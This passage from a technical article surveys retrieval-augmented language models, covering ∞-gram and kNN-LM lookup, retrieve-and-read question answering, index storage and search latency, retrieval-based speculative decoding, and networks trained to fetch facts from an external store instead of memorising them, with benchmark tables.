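When a model writes, its mistakes also carry over into later lookups, because it searches with text that includes its own earlier choices. In a perplexity test, each lookup uses the real text, so a bad prediction affects only one position. In the ∞-gram model, an out-of-place token usually makes the recent context a sequence that the corpus does not contain. The longest match may then shrink to that one token, and the next prediction comes from whatever followed it in unrelated documents. The token may instead complete a phrase that the corpus does contain, and lookup then continues that phrase even though it doesn't fit the passage.

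In preliminary experiments with the ∞-gram model, Liu and colleagues found that lookup sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, which made the model digress. Mixing lookup with a neural model's predictions lowered perplexity for every network they tested, but they warn that it may harm open-ended writing and that the combined model is not ready to replace neural models.

In kNN-LM, the lookup's measured predictions spread over more tokens as the generated text grew longer. This happened faster than it did for the network's own predictions, and the two disagreed more. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that the model's own text becomes less like anything in the datastore, which makes good neighbours harder to find. They also suspect that a network can often recover from a bad phrase by itself, while lookup keeps pulling it back towards similar phrases. They did not test this second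 idea or their proposed remedy, which is to use lookup only when it is confident.

This work used small models and a datastore of about 100 million tokens. Better models would write better text with or without lookup, but the two mechanisms, random sampling from lookup results and searches based on the model's own mistakes, do not depend on model size.

### Reading the text instead

These results apply to methods that mix probabilities. A model that reads the retrieved passages before the question, as in some of NVIDIA's experiments, can compare a cast list with a guest list.

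*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest test of this approach on question answering. Its corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens combined books, scientific papers, Wikipedia, program code and several years of web pages. For each question, the program found the three 256-word passages most similar to it and placed them in the prompt. The table gives results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, using this corpus and smaller ones.

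| Test | Alone | 2018 Wikipedia only | arXiv papers only | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.1 | 72.6 | 62.3 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 26.4 | 34.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 36.9 | 39.4 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| Perplexity on web text | 4.09 | 4.06 | 3.87 | 3.50 |

Reading, unlike mixing, produced large gains on factual questions. With fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, the 7-billion-weight model beat both the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and the newer Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

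Perplexity was nevertheless a poor guide to which text would help. Wikipedia alone produced the whole gain on Natural Questions, whose answers came from Wikipedia, but barely changed perplexity. The arXiv papers lowered perplexity more than any other single source, but the model answered slightly worse with them on three of the four tests. Shao and colleagues also removed every document that shared a run of eight or more tokens with the test. Much of the perplexity gain disappeared, so that part had come from repeated wording. Scores on Natural Questions hardly changed, because the gain there came from finding the fact.

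On MMLU and MedQA, which require more reasoning, retrieval helped less and did not lift a smaller model past a larger one. The 7-billion version with the full corpus had a lower perplexity than the 13-billion version alone, so retrieval made up for the smaller number of weights in perplexity but not on these tasks. The quality of the network also mattered. Pythia models, which were trained on less and poorer text than the open OLMo models, gained about as much from retrieval on factual questions. On MMLU, however, they stayed near random guessing even with 12 billion weights, while the OLMo models improved.

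### Better text for harder questions

Shao and colleagues suspected that their corpus lacked suitable material, such as textbooks. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, found good evidence for this. They built a 380-billion-word corpus, CompactDS, by filtering 894 billion words of web pages down to 172 billion and adding educational texts, mathematics pages, scientific papers, books and discussion forums. They also removed passages that closely resembled the test questions.

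Two models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, received ten passages per question. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | 8B alone | 8B with passages | 70B alone | 70B with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions) | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| AGI Eval (school and law entrance exams) | 56.2 | 58.9 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
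| GPQA physics (graduate level) | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| GPQA biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| GPQA chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |
| Average of five benchmarks, including MMLU | 48.3 | 55.1 | 68.8 | 71.2 |

The gain on MATH is the most surprising, because retrieval had hardly improved RETRO's perplexity on mathematics exercises. But a model that writes out its solution step by step can follow the method of a worked example. Retrieving from mathematics pages alone raised the smaller model's MATH score to 52.7, while it scored 46.1 and 48.4 with the two copies of Wikipedia tested.

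Retrieval closed about three-quarters of the gap between the two models on MMLU Pro, and about a third on MATH and on the average across tasks. The larger model is also a newer version, which accounts for part of the gap, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. At 70 billion weights, the average gain from retrieval shrank from 6.8 points to 2.4, and all three GPQA scores fell. Judged by task scores, CompactDS replaced some of the larger model's advantage on exam questions but very little of it on graduate-level science.

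Better selection of passages might let retrieval replace more of the knowledge stored in a model's weights. Lyu and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the three most helpful passages from the 100 that the search found. With these passages, the smaller model averaged 71.2 on MMLU, MMLU Pro and AGI Eval, slightly more than the larger model's 70.1 without passages. This is an upper limit, because no real system knows the answer in advance. But it shows that useful text was often in the corpus and that the search ranked it too low.

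### What reasoning models gain

Many models since late 2024 are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Evidence on whether ordinary documents help them is mixed. CompactDS raised the score of QwQ 32B, an early reasoning model, from 58.1% to 63.1% on the hardest part of GPQA. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, tested CompactDS on three other reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion weights, using a different search network. The average share of correct answers across six tests of mathematics, science and programming was 50.0% without retrieval, 43.7% with CompactDS and only 51.1% with passages from Google searches. On three of these tests, related models without the reasoning training gained modestly from CompactDS.

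Wu and colleagues argue that a reasoning model working on a hard problem usually lacks a method rather than a fact. They split solutions written by other models into 32 million short entries, each pairing a sub-question with a general procedure for answering it. When the model gets stuck during its chain of thought, it writes a search query for that step and receives a matching procedure. The full system raised the average to 58.0%. It also discards longer attempts, which are more often wrong, and doing that without retrieval gave 53.3%, so the procedures account for a little over half of the gain.

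Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern with stronger models in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for the retrieve-and-read approach.) They used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

| Text retrieved | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
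|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Random passages | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| CompactDS | 88.3 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
| Live web search | 83.3 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| Reasoning of an older model, in pieces | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| The same, rewritten as advice on likely mistakes | 93.3 | 81.7 | 76.7 |

The best corpus contained only 59,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, with the reasoning an earlier Gemini model had written while solving them. On 60 problems, GPT-5's gain from 86.7% to 93.3% means four more correct answers, and its gain from using CompactDS means one more. Gains on science and programming questions were smaller. The researchers removed near-copies of the test problems, and many of the AIME problems were newer than the collection. Stronger models than these three have since come out, and they have less room to improve on school mathematics.

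These results favour lookup, but they complicate the idea of replacing weights with text. The useful corpora in both studies came from the output of capable models, so the methods in them had first been in some network's weights. The models that used the text in the competition tests were also already strong.

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now treat search as a tool. The model first decides whether a question needs a search. If it does, the model writes a query, reads the results, and can search again before answering. Otherwise it answers from its weights, which are far larger than those in most of the experiments above. For the *Stargate* question, it could look up the cast, then the episode's guests, and compare the two lists in its chain of thought. Search-o1, a research system from 2025, works this way with QwQ 32B. It scored 63.6% on the hardest GPQA questions, against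 61.6% when the same model searched only once, at the start. Lyu and colleagues matched most of that gain with a single search of CompactDS. Searching repeatedly added little on those questions, perhaps because they were designed so that a web search would not reveal the answer. Search helps far more on obscure factual questions. In tests by Haas and colleagues, it raised the best models from about half right to nearly perfect.

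## What does lookup cost at inference?

Retrieval needs storage for the index, time for each search, and computation to process the results, all of which a model answering from its weights avoids. A method that needs little of one often needs a lot of another.

### Storing the index

The size of an index depends mostly on what it stores for each token. The table compares five indexes at 1.8 trillion tokens, roughly as many as RETRO and the largest ∞-gram tests searched.

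| Index | Bytes per token | Size for 1.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FM-index | about 1.5 | about 3 TB |
| Suffix array with its text | 7 | 13 TB |
| RETRO's database | 52 | 93 TB |
| kNN-LM, vectors compressed to 64 bytes | 64 | 115 TB |
| kNN-LM, full vectors | 4,096 | 7,400 TB |

Borgeaud and colleagues report the 93 terabytes. The other sizes are a published storage size per token multiplied by 1.8 trillion tokens. Infini-gram's suffix array takes seven bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for all 5 trillion tokens in its collections. The FM-index is 44% of the size of the text, and Xu and colleagues indexed the Pile's 1.3 terabytes of training text in 0.59 terabytes.

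kNN-LM's vectors, of 1,024 four-byte numbers each, take up so much room because there is one for every token, against one for every 64 tokens in RETRO. For a Wikipedia corpus of 4 billion tokens, Borgeaud and colleagues put the difference at 15 terabytes against 215 gigabytes.

Infini-gram keeps its whole index on disk, but vector search usually needs main memory, which costs far more. Lyu and colleagues say that a search of Shao and colleagues' 1.4-trillion-token collection takes several minutes unless one machine has more than 12 terabytes of main memory. Lyu and colleagues' own collection, CompactDS, holds 1.9 billion passages. Its full vectors would take 5.4 terabytes, but the compressed index takes 456 gigabytes, which a single large server can hold.

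An index is built only once, and building it takes fairly little computation. Liu and colleagues indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine without GPUs. For vector search, Shao and colleagues ran their text once through a network of 177 million weights. Training a 7-billion-weight model on the same text takes more than 100 times as much computation per token, because the model has about 40 times as many weights and a forward and backward pass together take roughly three times the work of a forward pass alone.

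### What compression gives up

The FM-index loses no information. It pays for its small size with slower searches. Compressed vectors, on the other hand, give only approximate distances.

Khandelwal and colleagues used 64-byte vectors to find neighbours on WikiText-103. When they recalculated the neighbours' distances from the full vectors, perplexity was 16.06. With the compressed distances it was 16.5, and without lookup it was 17.96, so compression cost about a quarter of the gain. (Xu, Alon and Neubig later saw approximate distances do slightly better than exact ones with another network, so the loss is not inevitable.)

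He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, found that reading the full vectors from disk slowed prediction to less than one token a second. They had more success using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which vectors vary most, to cut each vector from 1,024 numbers to 512. The search became 3.6 times faster, and perplexity improved slightly, from 16.65 to 16.40. Perplexity rose sharply below 256 numbers, and below 128 the lookup no longer helped.

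CompactDS searches compressed vectors in memory for a few hundred candidate passages, then ranks those candidates with full vectors from disk. With ten passages per question, this second step raised the 8-billion-weight Llama's score on MMLU Pro from 50.1% to 53.1%, and on MATH from 53.3% to 55.9%. The second step also uses a stronger network to compute its vectors, which probably accounts for part of the improvement, so these figures probably overstate the accuracy lost to compression.

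### Waiting for the search

When a model writes a 500-token answer, the waiting time depends on how long each search takes and how many searches the answer needs.

| Method | Text searched | Time per search | Searches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞-gram | 1.4 trillion tokens | 180 ms | 500 | 90 s |
| ∞-gram | 360 billion tokens | 88 ms | 500 | 44 s |
| kNN-LM | 50 million tokens | about 92 ms | 500 | 46 s |
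| RETRO | 1.8 trillion tokens | 10 ms | 8 | 0.08 s |

The ∞-gram times are averages for a full prediction on an eight-core machine with the index on a solid-state drive. The kNN-LM figure is calculated from speeds that Lu and colleagues measured in 2026, when lookup slowed a 7-billion-weight model from 53 tokens a second to 9.

The network alone takes 19 ms per token, or 53 tokens a second. If a large commercial model also takes about 20 ms, it writes the 500-token answer in 10 seconds. RETRO's searches add less than 1% to that time, while the ∞-gram search takes nine times as long as the writing. The ∞-gram search needs only the text so far, so it can run alongside the network, but the network would still be idle most of the time.

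Reusing matches from one token to the next would make lookup faster. Liu and colleagues timed predictions at unrelated positions, so each search had to find the longest match from scratch. When the program scored consecutive tokens and reused the previous match, the time per token fell from 135 ms to 20 ms. A program that generates text could also reuse matches, but it would still have to collect every possible next token, which took 39 ms for a 5-gram model on the same corpus. At that speed, the answer would need about 20 seconds of searching.

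The FM-index is even slower, because each character of the search string requires more disk reads. Xu and colleagues counted occurrences of strings of up to 10 characters in at most 0.4 seconds, but strings of 1,000 characters took 8 seconds on one web crawl and 25 seconds on a larger collection. Fetching 100 characters of surrounding text took up to 2 seconds. These times are acceptable for checking whether a test question has leaked, but too slow for a model that needs a new prediction every 20 ms.

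### Reading what comes back

An ∞-gram or kNN-LM lookup returns a list of probabilities, and mixing it into the network's prediction takes almost no computation. Retrieved passages take more because a network has to process them. RETRO uses a small encoder for this, which processes 128 tokens per passage. With 40 passages per chunk, the number that worked best for the largest model, the encoder processes 5,120 tokens for each 64-token chunk it helps predict.

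Passages placed in the prompt add to inference time because the main network has to read them. In *How to Discover Knowledge for FutureG* (2026), a study of questions about mobile-network standards, Qwen 2.5 took 0.31 seconds per question without passages and 1.83 seconds with them, excluding the search. According to *MemLLM* (2026), most of the time goes to reading because the passages run to thousands of tokens and the answers are short.

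*MemLLM* reduces this time by processing passages in advance and storing the network's intermediate results, so that the network can load them instead of processing the text again. For each token, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights produces two vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, these take about half a megabyte, compared with two bytes for the token itself. The method therefore suits a small collection, such as the documents on one person's device, or the most popular passages of a large one.

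Searching repeatedly makes a model read much more text. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared systems that search once against an agent, a model that explores a collection of files step by step. BM25, a classic way of ranking documents by shared keywords, used 5,800 tokens per question and scored 74.7. The agent scored 77.4 but used about 226,000 tokens, 39 times as many. On a larger collection, the agent used 343,000 tokens per question and its accuracy fell sharply.

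### Searching less often

RETRO is fast mainly because it searches once per chunk. At 10 ms per search, searching for every token would take 5 seconds for the 500-token answer. Searching once per chunk also means that RETRO generates the first 64 tokens without retrieved text, and that it can't search for a name that comes up in the middle of a chunk until the chunk is complete.

Another approach is to search only where lookup is likely to help. He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that lookup gave the right token at least as much probability as the network did on only 39% of tokens in WikiText-103. Mixing in the lookup made predictions worse on the other 61%. Skipping the search on those tokens would make the model faster and more accurate, if a program could identify them in advance.

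"Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models" trains a small network to choose, before each search, the weight λ given to the retrieved predictions. The network's inputs include the language model's vector for the context, the language model's confidence, and the number of different words that have followed the last few tokens in the training text. The system then skips the searches for the tokens with the smallest λ. Skipping half of the searches raised perplexity only from 16.65 to 16.67 and increased speed from 277 to 530 tokens a second.

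These speeds are for scoring existing text in bulk. The network alone scored 3,847 tokens a second, or 0.26 ms per token, and lookup raised this to 3.6 ms. Skipping half of the searches gives a limited gain because it removes only about half of the extra 3.35 ms, and the rest still takes longer than the network. Adding shorter vectors and a smaller datastore raised the speed to 1,835 tokens a second, with perplexity still at 16.67. That is 6.6 times as fast as plain kNN-LM but less than half as fast as the network without lookup.

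Skipping searches worked much less well on legal text. The network had trained on news, so it depended on a datastore of 19 million tokens of legal text. Its perplexity was 106.56 without lookup and 12.64 with it. Lookup did at least as well as the network on 76% of tokens, and the program could skip only 10% of searches before perplexity rose by 0.1. Selective search therefore saves the most searches when the weights hold most of the knowledge. A system that deliberately keeps facts out of its weights would have to search more often.

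The legal test also compared lookup with further training on the same 19 million tokens. Further training lowered the network's perplexity to 8.61 and kept its full speed of about 27,800 tokens a second. The fastest lookup version reached a perplexity of 12.29 at about 5,700 tokens a second, and the most accurate one reached 11.59 at 3,420.

*Efficient Machine Translation Domain Adaptation* (2022) caches recent lookup results for the text being translated and reuses them, so the program does not have to search at every step. The cached results came from a slightly different context, however, and may no longer fit.

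### Retrieved text as a draft

Retrieved text can also speed up a model without changing its output. A model normally produces one token per pass, and loading all its weights from memory takes most of the time in each pass. Checking a dozen proposed tokens in one pass therefore takes little longer than producing one. In speculative decoding, a faster method, usually a small network, proposes several tokens and the large network checks them together. *REST* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) replaces the small network with a search.

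1. The program looks in a suffix array for the last 16 tokens of the text so far. If it finds no match, it tries 15, then 14, and so on.
2. It collects what followed each match, up to 10 tokens, and merges the continuations into a tree, so that shared beginnings appear only once.
3. It keeps the 64 most frequent tokens in the tree as drafts.
4. The network computes its own choice at every position in one pass. The program accepts drafts up to the first disagreement and uses the network's choice there.

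Suppose a biography stops at "educated at Tr", and the search proposes "inity", "College" and "Cambridge". The network predicts "inity", "College" and "Dublin", so the program keeps the first two proposed tokens and replaces the third, producing three tokens in one pass.

The example also shows why drafting adds no knowledge. If the person really studied at Cambridge, the corpus supplied the right answer and the program discarded it. Every token in the output is one the network would have chosen by itself, as if λ were zero, so perplexity and accuracy stay the same. The method also avoids the harm that mixing can do to generated text, because the network rejects any irrelevant token it would not have written.

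Each search took less than 1 ms in this system, which used at most 27 gigabytes of text and index. Searching 2.7 million Python files let a 7-billion-weight version of Llama for programming run 2.36 times faster, going from 27.9 ms per token to 11.8 ms. Conversation is less repetitive than code, and two other models ran only 1.6 to 1.8 times faster on chat questions when the system searched conversations. Increasing the text and index from 0.9 to 27 gigabytes raised the speedup on code only from 1.83 to 2.36.

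These tests served one user at a time. The network checked up to 64 draft tokens in each pass and gained 2.65 tokens on average, so most of the checking was wasted. This matters little when the processor would otherwise be waiting for memory. On a busy server, the processor could be working on other users' answers, so the gain would probably be smaller.

Small draft networks are strong competitors to retrieval. In the 2023 tests, the best one was slower than retrieval with the 7-billion-weight programming model and as fast with the 13-billion version. Draft networks have improved since, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports speedups of 2 to 4 times for them, compared with 1.5 to 2 times for looking up repeated phrases in the prompt and the text written so far.

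Lookup keeps an advantage where text repeats, because it needs no training and almost no computation. A coding agent, for example, often copies long stretches of the files it is editing. *AgSpec* (2026) searches the current session, the files the agent has opened and a general corpus, and adjusts the length of its drafts based on how many tokens the network accepts. *Cacheback* (2025) replaces the large datastore with a small table of recent phrases, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from repetition within a text. Some of these methods are inexact. According to *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026), suffix decoding, which drafts from the prompt and earlier output, accepts a draft token only if it is the network's most probable choice. The output can then differ from what the network would have produced by sampling.

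### A smaller model with an index against a larger one without

Whether lookup is cheaper than extra weights depends on the prices of computing, memory and disk space. The comparisons below use round numbers, chosen for illustration:

- The cost of processing a token is proportional to the number of weights. Writing a million tokens costs one cent per billion weights, or 70 cents for a 70-billion-weight model.
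- Reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, because a network can read many tokens in a single pass.
- A machine that holds an ∞-gram index on disk costs $1 an hour. One with enough memory for CompactDS costs $4 an hour.
- Searching costs nothing beyond the machine, and the one-time costs of training and indexing do not count.

The first comparison is between Llama 2 13B with an ∞-gram index of 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 2 70B alone. In 2024, the 13B model with the index had the lower perplexity, 4.42 against 4.65. It saves 57 cents of network time per million tokens, so the index machine has to serve 1.75 million tokens an hour, or almost 490 a second, to pay for itself. At 180 ms per lookup, it would have to run about 88 lookups at once. Each lookup reads the disk several hundred times, so this would take very fast drives, and the published timings do not show whether the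 search slows down under such a load. The user would also wait 90 seconds for a 500-token answer. The comparison covers only perplexity, not writing quality.

The second pair, from the 2025 tests of Lyu and colleagues, is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and ten passages from CompactDS, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and no passages. Ten passages of 256 words are about 3,400 tokens. If the question has 100 tokens, the smaller system reads about 3,500 tokens, which costs as much as writing 700. The larger model reads only the question, which costs as much as writing 20.

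| Length of answer | 8 billion weights with passages, per 1,000 answers | 70 billion weights alone, per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 5.7 cents | 2.1 cents |
| 68 tokens | 6.1 cents | 6.2 cents |
| 500 tokens | 9.6 cents | 36.4 cents |
| 5,000 tokens | 45.6 cents | $3.51 |

For answers shorter than about 68 tokens, the small model costs more even without counting the index. At 500 tokens it saves 26.8 cents per thousand answers, which covers the $4-an-hour machine at about 15,000 answers an hour, or four a second. With long chains of reasoning, one answer every three seconds is enough to cover it.

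The small model with retrieval is cheaper to run than the larger model when answers are long, but it is less accurate. On MATH, where the models wrote out their solutions, the retrieved passages closed only about a third of the gap to the larger model. The small system came closer on MMLU Pro, but it costs more than the larger model there because multiple-choice questions need only short answers.

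Lookup helps most on factual questions, which also have short answers. Shao and colleagues showed that Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and three passages beat the 13-billion version on trivia questions. Three passages are about 1,000 tokens, so with a 20-token question and a 10-token answer, the smaller model with passages costs about eight times as much to run as the larger one without them. The same money would pay for a model of about 107 billion weights without passages. That model would store more knowledge than the 13-billion one, but in 2025 even the best commercial models, answering from their weights alone, got only about half of the hardest short factual questions right. For such questions the passages are worth their cost, which at these prices is about one cent for every 700 answers.

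## Can a model be trained to look facts up instead of learning them?

Most experiments so far have added retrieval to a model already trained on ordinary text. This is a poor test of whether retrieval can replace knowledge in the weights, because the knowledge is already there. When the model answers correctly with a retrieved passage, it may have been able to answer without it, and when retrieval fails, it can still use the facts in its weights. The weights that store those facts also aren't freed for other uses. Even RETRO, which could retrieve text throughout its training, predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with retrieval turned off.

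A better test is to keep the facts out of the weights from the start. If the store replaces part of the weights, a network trained with it should do better than an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same text. Without the store, it should do worse on facts than the ordinary network.

### Writing a database query for each fact

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained networks in this way. (Zhao and colleagues first posted the work in May 2025 with "Large Memory" in the title instead of "Limited Memory".) They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as Georges Bizet, birthplace, Paris. Before training, a program inserts a database query and its result ahead of each fact in the text:

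Georges Bizet was born in [Georges Bizet, birthplace → Paris] Paris.

The network then trains on next-token prediction as usual, except that the loss excludes the value inside the brackets. It still has to predict the query, so it learns when to look something up and what to look up. When it reaches the second "Paris", the answer is already in the context, so the network only has to copy it. If an ordinary network gives "Paris" a probability of 1/8, the loss on that token is three bits, and training stores the fact in the weights by adjusting them to reduce that loss. With the answer already in the context, the loss is close to zero, so training does little to store the fact.

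When the trained network generates text, it writes a query, and the program inserts the value of the stored entry whose vector is closest to the query's. If no entry is similar enough, the program inserts the word "unknown".

GPT-4o added queries to 1,000 documents. A Llama model with 8 billion weights learned from these to annotate the other 3 billion tokens of a Wikipedia corpus, which produced 54.6 million entries. Zhao and colleagues then trained four networks with 124 million to 382 million weights, along with ordinary networks of the same designs.

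One test of the networks was FactScore, which has a model write biographies and measures the share of its claims that a trusted source supports. The largest network scored 31.9% and its ordinary counterpart scored 14.0%. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, about 18 times as many as the largest network, scored 34.0%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how many facts to move out of the weights. They ranked the facts by how much a lookup helped the network predict them. Someone's former job as head of a biomedical company ranked high, while Kagoshima District's location in Kagoshima Prefecture ranked near the bottom. For the network with 176 million weights, moving out the top half of the facts raised FactScore from 10.1% to 26.1%, and moving out all of them raised it to 30.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the facts that are hardest for the network to learn, but moving out the easy ones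 did no harm.

Training the largest network took 1.7 times as much computation as training its ordinary counterpart, because the queries make the text longer. Annotating the corpus took another 1.5 times, although the annotations can be reused. The finished network needed 21 ms per token, compared with 9.5 ms for the ordinary one.

### Fetching a fact without writing a query

Many facts do not fit the pattern of subject, relation and value, and a query written in words can be too vague or worded unlike the entry it should match. Feldman and colleagues, from the same university, Cornell, removed both restrictions in July 2026 with Co-LMLM, short for continuous-query limited memory language model. It works in five steps:

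1. **Mark the facts.** Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the facts in 60,000 documents, and two small models learned from these to process the rest of the corpus. One marks the words that state a fact. The other writes a question that those words answer, such as "Where was Georges Bizet born?", and rewords the answer.
2. **Leave them out of the loss.** In the training text, an opening marker, the reworded fact and a closing marker come before the original words. The prediction loss skips the reworded fact and the closing marker. It includes the opening marker, because the network has to learn when to look something up.
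3. **Train the marker to fetch the fact.** The network's final-layer vector at the opening marker serves as the search query. The same network also reads the question and produces a vector for it. Training pulls these two vectors together and pushes the marker's vector away from the other questions in the batch.
4. **Build the store.** The trained network reads the corpus once more. For each fact, the program stores the vector at the opening marker, the exact words of the fact and a reference to the source document.
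5. **Look up and paste.** While generating text, the network writes an opening marker whenever it needs a fact. The program finds the closest stored vector, pastes its words into the context and adds the closing marker, and the network continues from there. If no vector is similar enough, the network answers from its weights.

The training in step 3 works like a multiple-choice test. The marker's vector has a similarity s to each question in the batch, and the probability that it picks its own question is

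e^(s_own / 0.07) / (sum of e^(s / 0.07) over all questions in the batch)

Suppose there are only two questions, with similarities of 0.8 for the right one and 0.5 for the other. The right question's term is e^(0.3 / 0.07), or about 73, times as large as the other's, so its probability is 73/74 and the loss is close to zero. If the similarities were equal, the probability would be 1/2 and the loss would pull the right pair closer together. The network minimizes its prediction loss plus a quarter of this loss.

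kNN-LM also searches with a network's internal vectors, but nobody trained those vectors for searching, and its lookup votes on the next token. Co-LMLM trains its vectors to find facts and then reads the words it retrieves. It also stores one entry per fact and not one per token, which comes to about 240 million entries for the 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

Searching with a vector worked better than searching with words. Feldman and colleagues trained a variant of Co-LMLM on the same text but had it write out a question before each lookup. With 360 million weights, the variant answered 7.5% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, the test of obscure facts, while Co-LMLM answered 21.7%. The variant took 28.6 ms to write and encode a question, while Co-LMLM took 2.2 ms to produce a vector.

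The annotations contain errors. Claude Opus 5 judged 76% of a sample of 790 to be fully correct. The marking model found 97% of the real facts but also marked many phrases that were not facts. Some of the questions contained information that appeared later in the document, so a little knowledge still gets into the weights.

### Perplexity with perfect and actual lookup

Feldman and colleagues trained two versions of Co-LMLM, with 135 million and 360 million weights, on the Wikipedia corpus, along with ordinary networks of the same sizes. They measured perplexity on 1,000 articles from Simple English Wikipedia. None of these articles were in the training corpus, but most of their facts appear in the main English Wikipedia in different words, so the test rewards finding facts more than copying sentences. It is also an easy test for lookup, because the store contains nearly everything the articles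 mention.

The score has two versions. The oracle version pastes the correct fact at every marker, which shows how well the network would predict if its searches never failed. The other runs the actual search and pastes whatever it finds. With the actual search, perplexity was 11.8 at 135 million weights, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary network. At 360 million weights, it was 10.5, compared with 14.0. These reductions are 19% and 27% of the gap between the ordinary network's perplexity and 1.

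Even the score with actual lookup is somewhat inflated, because the test text already contains the markers. The network does not have to determine when to search, and each marker is a strong hint that a name, date or number comes next.

The paper's appendix therefore includes a worst-case score, which adds the bits needed to predict the markers to the total without counting the markers as tokens. Suppose a passage has 20 ordinary tokens that take 60 bits in all to predict, or 3 bits each, for a perplexity of 8. If it also has two markers that take 2 bits each, the worst-case score is 64 bits divided by 20 tokens, or 3.2 bits per token, for a perplexity of 9.2. This score is too harsh because it ignores the possibility that the network could have produced the same passage with markers in other places or with none. Feldman and colleagues place the realistic figure between the two scores. Co-LMLM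 still beat the ordinary networks on the worst-case score.

They also trained a 360-million-weight version on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. On held-out pages, a store built only from Wikipedia worked poorly. Adding facts from the web pages enlarged the store from 240 million entries to 2.2 billion and lowered perplexity a good deal. The network then predicted the pages better than SmolLM2-360M, an open model of the same size that had trained on 4 trillion tokens, including the held-out pages.

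A bigger store could also make the right entry harder to find. Lu and colleagues warn that their system, which retrieves one fact per question from a searchable list, could pick the wrong fact more often as the list grows. In Co-LMLM, however, the ninefold larger store raised perplexity on Simple English Wikipedia only slightly.

### Disconnecting the store

The table gives scores, in per cent, for the 360-million-weight networks trained on Wikipedia. The PopQA questions used here are about obscure subjects, those whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. In T-REx, the network has to complete a factual sentence.

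| Test | Ordinary network | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM without its store |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Feldman and colleagues disconnected the store by preventing the network from writing the opening marker, so it had to answer from its weights. This test gives the strongest evidence that knowledge moved to the store, because a high score with the store connected could simply mean that the network had each fact in both places. In that case, it would still do about as well as the ordinary network with the store disconnected, as RETRO did.

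The largest fall, from 21.2% to 0.7% on SimpleQA Verified, is less informative than the results on T-REx, because the ordinary network scored only 0.3% on SimpleQA Verified and so had hardly any knowledge of these facts to lose. On T-REx, the ordinary network completed 46.3% of the sentences, while Co-LMLM without its store completed 27.4%, although both had trained on the same articles. The networks of the same size trained on web pages showed a similar difference, with 50.5% for the ordinary one and 33.3% for the one without its store. These two networks scored 18.6% and 9.2% on TriviaQA. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar drop on T-REx, to 38.5% compared with 52.0% for the ordinary network.

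FactScore was an exception, since the disconnected network did better on it than the ordinary one. It may have made vaguer claims that were easier to support.

The test may also miss knowledge that is in the weights but hard for the network to express. Throughout training, nearly every name and date came after a pasted fact, so the network had little practice at stating facts unaided. A stricter test would briefly retrain the disconnected network on some of the facts and check whether it recovers others.

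Keeping facts out of the weights had little effect on the networks' general abilities. On five tests of common sense and simple science, where guessing scores 30.7% on average, the 360-million-weight networks trained on Wikipedia scored 41.8% without lookup training and 40.6% with it. Those trained on web pages scored 55.0% without it and 55.1% with it. One hope for this method is that freeing weights from storing facts will make networks better at other things, but there is no sign of that at this size.

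### Where ordinary training still wins

In the paper's best-known comparison, on SimpleQA Verified, Co-LMLM trained on web pages scored 21.7%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison favors Co-LMLM because it could look up the answers, while the other models relied on memory and Claude often declined to answer. By 2025, the best large models had passed 50% from their weights alone.

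SmolLM2-1.7B is a more useful comparison. It has nearly five times as many weights as the larger Co-LMLM and was trained on about 120 times as many tokens (11 trillion).

| Test | Co-LMLM, 360 million weights | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.9 | 45.1 |
| T-REx | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| PopQA | 50.6 | 24.0 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 21.7 | 2.1 |
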